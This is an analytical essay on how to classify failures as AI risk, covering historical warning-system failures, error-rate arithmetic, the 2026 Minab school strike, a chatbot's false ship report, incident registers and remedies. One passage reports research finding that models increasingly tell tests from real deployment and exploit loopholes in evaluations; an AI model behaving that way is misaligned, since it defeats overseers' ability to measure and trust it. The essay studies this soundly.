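Subdivision helps only if people do it, and often they don't. Twenty-seven documents never defined what they meant by AI, and Slattery and colleagues put about a fifth of the risks they coded for cause under "other", because the source was ambiguous or attributed the risk to an interaction between people and machines. But a narrow label can also hide useful lessons. An engineer who builds a trained launch detector and studies only AI failures won't learn that NORAD once sent its test messages in the format of a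 real warning. The argument from remedies is therefore a good reason to record what kind of component failed and how, but a much weaker reason to leave any failure out.

### The case for inclusion

Those who would count the historical failures argue from different premises:

1. The danger comes from handing decisions to machines when people have little time to intervene, whatever technique the machines use.
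2. People stop calling a technique AI once it becomes ordinary, so a boundary based on technique will not last.
3. AI components are entering the same systems and failing by the same routes.

If all of this is true, leaving out the old failures means ignoring most of the available evidence about a continuing danger.

Time pressure was part of the danger for the Patriot crews of 2003, and it can increase without any change in how the systems work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. The pressure to match an opponent's speed would exist whether the opponent's system used a trained model or fixed rules.

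Other failures fit the premise badly because they did not involve a machine's decision that people had no time to correct. FirstEnergy's operators had nearly two hours between the alarm stalling and the grid collapsing. The British flight-planning computer caused disruption in 2023 by stopping so that it would not give controllers a doubtful plan.

The premise that the whole danger is hurried and irreversible commitment may also be too broad. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention a well-known interpretation of the First World War in which Europe's railways helped to cause it, because interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much this mattered, but under the premise the timetables of 1914 would count as an AI risk. Supporters can reply that AI risk in the broad sense requires a machine that takes over a decision, and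 that a timetable is only a plan that people carry out. This excludes the railways, but supporters must then accept that the machine matters as well as the haste. The machine's technique may then matter too, because it affects how often the machine is wrong and whether anybody can find out why.

To show that the boundary of what counts as AI shifts, Scott and Yampolskiy quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." They add that the label also depends on fashion, since far fewer companies describe their products as AI during an "AI winter", when interest in the field collapses, than during a boom.

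This is a good reason to count image recognition even after its makers start calling it machine vision, and perhaps to count old expert systems. It doesn't apply to the Patriot's clock, because nobody ever called a clock AI. A definition such as "trained on data" can also stay fixed while what people call AI changes, since it will cover the same programs in thirty years, however ordinary they have become.

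Scott and Yampolskiy limit their broad sense of AI failure by asking whether the software was applying intelligence "in even the narrowest sense", where intelligence means an ability to achieve goals in many environments. But they didn't keep to this limit in their catalogue, which includes a design flaw in Intel's chips, although they had ruled out hardware, and a digital exchange that lost $137 million because the only person with the master password died. No machine made a decision in either case. These entries don't refute the broad sense, but they show how easily a list of AI failures can grow to include any failure involving a computer.

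If CNN's sources are right, the 2026 ship report gives some support to the claim that AI components are entering the same systems. A chatbot reportedly did an analyst's job of identifying the ship, and officers nearly acted on its wrong answer, much as earlier crews had acted on wrong tracks.

But some routes to failure are new. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in their evaluations. In 1979, by contrast, NORAD's software could not tell a test from an attack. A designer who learned only from the older failures would not think to check whether a system behaves differently during testing.

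### Whether old failure rates carry over

Even where a trained system fails by an old route, it may not fail as often. Suppose a warning system makes $N$ identifications a year and gets a share $e$ of them wrong, and people catch a share $c$ of the errors. The expected number of errors that get past them is

$$N\,e\,(1-c).$$

Imagine an old program that raises two false alarms a year, of which officers catch 99 in 100. That leaves 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. A trained model replaces it and raises only one false alarm every two years. The officers, who now see so few, grow less suspicious and catch 90 in 100. The expected number is then

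$$0.5\times(1-0.90)=0.05,$$

or one in 20 years. The machine's errors have become four times rarer, and the errors that matter two and a half times more frequent. With a smaller loss of vigilance the change would have been an improvement. The old record contains neither of the new figures, so it can't predict which will happen.

The error rate also depends on what the system encounters. Let $w$ be the share of unusual inputs, and suppose that a model gets one ordinary input in 10,000 wrong and one unusual input in ten. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, the overall error rate is

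$$0.999\times0.0001+0.001\times0.1\approx0.02\ \text{per cent}.$$

In a crisis, with jamming and aircraft off their normal routes, $w$ might rise to 5 per cent. The rate becomes

$$0.95\times0.0001+0.05\times0.1\approx0.51\ \text{per cent},$$

which is about 25 times as high, although nobody has changed the model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" of this general kind: tests before deployment often make a system look more useful than it proves to be, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

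Failure rates measured under one set of conditions are also hard to apply to another when the software is hand-written. Short runs of the Patriot's computer did not show what would happen after 100 hours. This difficulty therefore doesn't distinguish trained systems from older ones, and it isn't a reason to exclude the older failures from AI risk. But even if they are included, the average number of false alarms per year since 1979 can't tell us the risk from a trained detector.

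The old failures are more informative about $c$, the share of errors that people catch. That share depends on whether operators find out that a component has stopped working, whether they have a second source that fails independently, and whether they have time to consult it. Putting a new model in an old control room leaves many of these conditions unchanged, so designers can use the record of old failures as a list of weaknesses to look for, though they can't use it to predict how often each will matter.

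### Replacing the component

A middle position counts a failure as AI risk if and only if the harm would not have happened with ordinary software or clerks doing the AI component's work. This test excludes the failures at NORAD, Dhahran and FirstEnergy, because the systems involved had no known AI component. Newer cases have to be judged one at a time.

Suppose a navy screens 1,000 ships a day for smuggled weapons, and nearly all of them are innocent. A trained model wrongly labels 0.5 per cent of the ships as suspicious, or five a day. Officers check 80 per cent of these labels and always spot the mistake. Patrol boats board the other wrongly labelled ships without a check, so on average they board one innocent ship a day.

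The navy could instead use a program with hand-written rules about routes, speeds and flags, which wrongly labels 2 per cent of ships. Or it could employ clerks to read each ship's papers. The clerks wrongly label 1 per cent but can only get through 400 ships a day. Because they attach the papers to each label, the officers can check 95 per cent of them. The wrong boardings over 100 days are

$$100\,N\,e\,(1-c).$$

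| Who screens the ships | Ships per day ($N$) | Wrongly labelled ($e$) | Labels checked ($c$) | Wrong boardings in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 100 |
| Hand-written rules | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 400 |
| Clerks | 400 | 1% | 95% | 20 |

The model has prevented 300 wrong boardings compared with the rules but caused 80 compared with the clerks, so the result of the test depends on which replacement somebody chooses. The company that sold the model will choose the rules, while the owner of a boarded ship will choose the clerks. A sensible approach is to use whatever the navy would actually have done without the model, but this may be hard to establish years later.

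Without the model, the navy might have relied on clerks and screened only 400 of the 1,000 ships. In that case, any wrong boarding among the other 600 would not have happened without the model, however accurate it is, because nobody would have screened those ships. The navy would also have missed any smugglers it caught among them, and a count of wrong boardings leaves out that benefit.

Totals can also mislead about whether the model caused a particular wrong boarding. Clerks would have caused only 20, so at least 80 of the model's 100 would not have happened with clerks. The rules would have caused 400, which might include all of the model's 100 or none of them, depending on whether the two programs make mistakes about the same ships. The model could therefore cause a quarter as many wrong boardings as the rules and still be the reason each of those 100 ships was boarded.

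For one particular ship, investigators would have to run its data through the old rules or give its papers to clerks who do not know how the case ended. The 2026 ship report needs the same kind of check, which would require the material the chatbot worked from and analysts who had not heard the story.

### When several causes were necessary

The replacement test works best when nothing else had to go wrong. In most of the accidents since 1979, several things did.

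Suppose 60 of the 100 wrongly boarded ships had a broken transponder, the radio that broadcasts a ship's identity and position, and the model would have cleared them if it had received the signal. Working transponders would then have prevented 60 boardings. A rule that officers must check every label would have prevented all 100, and clerks would have prevented at least 80. These figures add up to at least 240 because one boarding can depend on all three conditions. They are therefore not shares of a total and cannot be used to calculate what fraction of the harm was due to AI.

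If all three conditions were necessary in a ship's case, the test identifies the model as a cause, and the matching tests identify the transponder and the missing check as causes too. This is a problem only if the failure must be given a single label, because the test can't rank causes that were each necessary.

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually combine errors on several levels, from weak regulation to careless operators. But they think most accidents have a main contributor, whose failure is the direct cause and which should be the focus of most prevention. In the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, they identify the main contributor as the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the same crash to argue the opposite. In their account, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash,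 but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project.

Better recognition might have made the car slow down sooner. A working brake would have prevented the crash, if that account is right, and a safety driver who was watching the road might have too. Under the replacement test, all three failures would count as causes, so the test gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Turchin and Denkenberger's choice depends on a separate view about where prevention works best, and the switched-off brake makes their choice look doubtful.

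The test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough. For example, the model might label a freighter suspicious on the same morning that an informer sends the navy a false tip about it. The patrol boat would still have gone out if only one of these had been missing, so replacing one at a time would rule out both as causes, although nothing else caused the boarding. Investigators can fix this by also removing both causes together, but they have to know about the informer first.

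The AI system that changed the outcome may also be separate from the system that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the possibility that AI will help a country find its rival's missile submarines. The rival might then prepare to launch faster in a crisis, before it loses its weapons. If its old warning computers, which contain no AI, reported an attack that wasn't happening, its leaders would have less time to discover the mistake. Investigators would find no AI in those computers, even if the other country's submarine-tracking software was the reason nobody had waited for a second radar report.

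## How the classification changes counts, blame and remedies

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Over the following months, journalists and AI incident registers variously attributed the deaths to people, to AI, or to a chain of failures involving both. They disagreed more about what it takes for AI to count as a cause than about the facts.

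### The strike on the school

Satellite images leave little doubt that the building was a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. A wall was built between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Military Times. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image of people in front of the school three months before the strike. It is nearly as certain that the United States was responsible. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR says it has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation reached that conclusion, though the government has not publicly accepted it.

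The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries their account, and The New Indian Express sets it out in stages:

1. The main American intelligence database had listed the site as an IRGC facility for years, and nobody changed the label when it became a school.
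2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
3. In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.
4. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout.
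5. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, never looked at it.

Parts of this account are uncertain. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a note "saying one was a school", but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Those would date from about 2019, yet NDTV also describes a commercial image from 2018 showing painted walls and a football pitch. Either the military's images were older or poorer than reported, a problem newer images would solve, or they showed a school and nobody recognised it, in which case newer images would not help.

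Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in this account, but the claim is CNN's. If the claim is right, the people approving targets had been warned, so they bear more of the blame and the analyst's lost note matters less.

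The Pentagon's full report could settle some of this. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the finished or nearly finished report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline has little force while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but that judgment about the attack doesn't settle what part software played in it.

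The death tolls also differ. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the count of 156 that Minab's prosecutor announced in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Earlier counts were higher. Reuters (2026) quoted Iranian officials in March as saying that 168 children had died, most of them girls, while Military Times reported at least 168 deaths in total. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the total at 175 or more. The prosecutor's figure is probably the most reliable, because it is itemised and came after the confusion of the first weeks, although he is an official of a country at war. His list has 73 boys and 47 girls, which contradicts the officials' statement in March that most of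 the children were girls.

### Maven's part in it

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff choose and rank targets. It includes Anthropic's Claude model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) says that such models scan and summarise documents, and that the compound had probably been on a human-made list for a long time. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly ranked sites already on the list.

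No published account describes Maven misidentifying a school as a barracks. The case that it contributed rests on what it failed to detect and how fast it worked. According to Bloomberg, some military personnel expected Maven to identify inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Each side may have assumed the other was checking. Maven also helped staff prepare in days a number of targets that would normally have taken much longer, which left less time for each one.

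Whether this counts as AI risk in the middle sense depends on whether "contributed" covers speeding up the process. The software may have handled every record correctly and still made the mistake more likely to go uncorrected.

### Humans, AI or a chain of failures

In March, Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

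The first part of this has held up well, since every later account agrees that the wrong label came from people. The second part is much weaker, because it compares the strike with a system that nobody was using. The system in use was Maven, and no account reports that it flagged anything as doubtful. Albergotti wrote that the initial speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong, but by September officials involved in the inquiry were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. They described an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision.

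NDTV drew on the same Bloomberg investigation for its headline about an "AI 'Kill Chain'". "Kill chain" is the standard military term for the steps from intelligence to the launch of a weapon, and people performed most of those steps at Minab. Semafor's headline described where the error began and NDTV's described how it went uncaught, but a reader who saw only the two headlines would think one of them must be false.

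The label also determines who has to answer for the deaths. Under "human error", the blame is spread across thousands of intelligence staff, so in practice it falls on nobody in particular. Elish described the reverse pattern, in which the nearest operator takes the blame. If the deaths are put down to "AI error", Palantir and Anthropic are responsible. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, rejects both labels in Military Times, saying that a commander will be held responsible and "not a machine or a software engineer". In Congress, Representative Thomas Massie places responsibility above the commander, with a resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that cites his cuts to civilian protection, as DeCamp reports.

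A chain of failures describes the evidence best, but that description is also convenient for an institution, because the people responsible for each failure can blame another. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, rejected that defence when he said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His point holds even if the database was bad, because checking it was part of the command's job.

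### What the registers count

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses the definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and this category includes near misses. Because the definition of an incident includes indirect links, Minab would qualify if Maven's speed reduced the time for checking. But the definition sets no limit on how indirect the link may be, so it might also cover an AI tool that scheduled the missile crews' shifts.

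The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models apply this definition. A news service groups articles into events and passes on those it has tagged with an AI concept. One model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, and a third writes the title and summary. The monitor can therefore record a strike only if reporters mention AI. It would have missed an equally deadly strike that resulted from an equally outdated label if nobody had asked about Maven.

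The monitor can also count one event more than once. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. Minab returned to the news in June, July, September and October, and the monitor already has at least two entries that seem to concern it. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* puts the toll at more than 175 deaths and says that Maven's "algorithmic recommendations contributed" to the attack. The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) puts it at more than 160 and blames an "AI-enabled target recognition error", though no official is known to have described one. Adding the two figures would give 335 deaths, more than twice the prosecutor's figure. Both entries carry a notice that a machine wrote the text, and the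 OECD says that it does not verify the information.

Even the monitor's overall rate is uncertain. Its methodology gives around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, which works out to about 3,650 or 10,950 a year.

The AI Incident Database has human editors and accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry does not mean that the AI did anything wrong. The title of *Incident 1492* calls Maven a "Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System" that was "Reportedly Implicated" in the strike. One of the two attached articles is a Guardian piece whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is more worrying. But the page also has machine-assigned labels from the MIT repository's taxonomy, which list "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. A researcher who downloads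 the labels without the title will miss the editor's hedges about whether Maven used AI and whether it was involved in the strike.

The database also lists the Soviet false alarm of 1983, although Oko's software probably contained nothing that the OECD would call AI. Near harms count as incidents in this database but as hazards in the OECD's scheme, so the two totals measure different things even where they cover the same events.

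| Case | OECD definitions | AI Incident Database | Broad sense of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Hazard, but only if the software was AI | Listed | Yes |
| Dhahran, 1991 | No, as far as anyone knows | Outside the rule, with no AI implicated | Yes |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Hazard | Fits the rule as a near harm | Yes |
| Minab, 2026 | Incident, if Maven contributed at all | Listed | Only if suggesting or ranking a target is a decision |

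Of these four cases, one counts as an incident under the OECD's definitions, three under the database's rule, three or four in the broad sense and none in the narrow sense. A rising total in either register may mean that AI is doing more harm, but it may equally mean that reporters mention AI more often or that one strike has stayed in the news. The number of entries also does not measure severity. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for two chatbots that misidentified a genuine photograph of the Minab graves, and a simple count gives that entry the same weight as the strike.

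### The report about the Chinese ship

The false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship is a clearer case of AI error than Minab, if CNN's anonymous sources are right. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as related to nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

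The second step may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting documents in that format, and this one does not seem to have shown where its central claim came from. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it. Keating notes that CNN's account does not make clear how they discovered the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

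Coverage of this incident also classified it inconsistently. The Straits Times summary says that an analyst mistakenly identified the cargo, while Campbell's (2026) headline, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, gives AI the main role. CNN's sources described both a chatbot's wrong answer and an analyst who passed it on without checking it, but the summary and the headline each mention only one of these.

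At Minab the software passed on an error from a human record, whereas the error about the ship seems to have started in the software and been repeated by people until someone looked again. The officials were also examining only one ship, while the reviewers in February had more than 1,000 targets. Workload may explain the different outcomes better than anything about the two AI systems.

### A person in the loop

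Keating argues that having a human make the final decision, the remedy many people would insist on, offers much less protection than it seems to. The person in the loop at Minab wrongly believed that the site was military, and the officers who sent aircraft towards the ship wrongly believed that it carried nuclear parts. Keating attributes the ship report to automation bias. He also cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, which was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar case to Congress in September.

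Adding more people does not necessarily help, because they may all read the same record. Suppose that $n$ reviewers examine a wrongly labelled site, and that each has a chance $c$ of noticing the mistake. Suppose also that for a share $s$ of wrong labels, all the evidence the reviewers can see agrees with the label, so that none of them can notice anything. The chance that the mistake gets through is

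$$s+(1-s)(1-c)^n.$$

If five reviewers each catch 80 per cent of mistakes and $s=0$, about one wrong label in 3,000 gets through. If $s$ is 10 per cent, one in ten gets through, and ten reviewers would do no better than five. These figures are invented, but the Minab target also went through several reviews without anyone correcting its label. The reviewers needed a source that did not depend on the database, such as a recent photograph or the school's own website.

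The reply is that this shows human review is not enough, but review can still help. The ship is evidence of that, since people stopped that operation. Petrov did something similar in 1983. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were bad intelligence officers before AI, but that AI makes people more confident in an assessment and less able to see where the data came from. On that view, the remedy is to show people the sources. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that his operators always give the final command, to keep civilians from being hit.

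The reply is sound but limited, because the successes are a biased sample. People hear about the ship because somebody caught the error. If forces bomb a mislabelled warehouse and nobody is hurt, nobody may learn that the label was wrong. The known cases therefore can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Also, a rule that only requires a human decision doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will have enough time or a second source.

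### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Perset and Aranda modelled their own definition on the draft Act.

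The definition leaves out near misses, since one of the harms must have occurred. If a trained model almost blacked out a region, the incident would not qualify. Even an actual blackout might not qualify if power returned the next morning, because that suggests the disruption was serious but reversible. It would qualify if anyone died, since deaths count separately.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it would not apply to American forces in Iran anyway. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, a company that sells one chatbot to banks and to a navy still has duties under the Act for its civilian sales, but presumably need not report an error made in naval intelligence. A European count of serious incidents will therefore include failures in hospitals and power grids but none in missile defence, so it will not be evidence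 that military systems are safer.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check whether either side complies. It is also narrow. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 would not have violated it, because a person stood between the computers and any launch. Neither would an AI system that reports a false attack to a president who has five minutes to respond. The statement usefully rules out machines that launch weapons by themselves, but most of the failures since 1979 happened earlier in the process, when a machine or database gave people false information.

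### What each label leads people to repair

If Minab was a data failure, the remedy is to fix the database. The Decoder describes one called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. Linking them would have let targeting staff see the 2019 note. Some specialists also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to check. Blaming humans can therefore lead to more AI in targeting, which would alarm some of the people who blamed AI.

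A finding of human error leads instead to changes in training and procedure. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It's unclear whether anyone did this before the strike. Making vetting compulsory would require little except time. Shanahan also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it in 2017. Training would probably have helped more in the ship case, where one analyst could have reread the manifest. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts may trust these tools too readily. But training needs a standard to teach, and officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* say there is no single standard for checking AI output.

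Security is the remedy for malicious code, but no account of either case suggests tampering. Stronger passwords would not have corrected the wrong label. Security does become relevant once the other repairs begin. For example, if targeting software consults public maps, an enemy can add a fake school to the map next to a missile battery.

Calling the strike an AI incident leads people to test the model, so the choice of test matters. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Even a perfect score would not have saved the school, because the target was already labelled when it reached the system. A more useful test would plant outdated records among sound ones and count how many the system flags. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since given Maven functions that re-examine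 the underlying intelligence, although the company denies that its software was at fault.

Such a checker creates work of its own. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels, and that the checker flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags

$$0.90\times20+0.05\times980=18+49=67$$

targets, and misses two bad ones. If each flag takes an analyst two hours, the flags need 134 hours of work. That is far less than the 2,000 hours that a full review of every target would take, but it is still time that a commander in a hurry may not allow.

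The broad sense of AI risk leads to limits on what people hand over to automated systems and how fast. One limit would tie the number of targets to the number of people available to examine them. If a civilian-harm team has three 12-hour days to examine 1,000 targets, one person working alone has about two minutes for each, and ten people dividing the list have about 22. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025, and that current and former officials think its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. These officials may be biased, since some of them presumably worked on the programme, but the calculation above supports their view.

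Of these remedies, only a limit on the number of targets also deals with volume. Albergotti suggests that automation could prove safer on average, as he believes self-driving cars are, but concedes that it also makes more strikes possible. If better software halves the share of wrong targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, while the number of targets rises from 200 to 1,000 a day, wrong strikes rise from two a day to five, even though an evaluation of the software's error rate would show an improvement.
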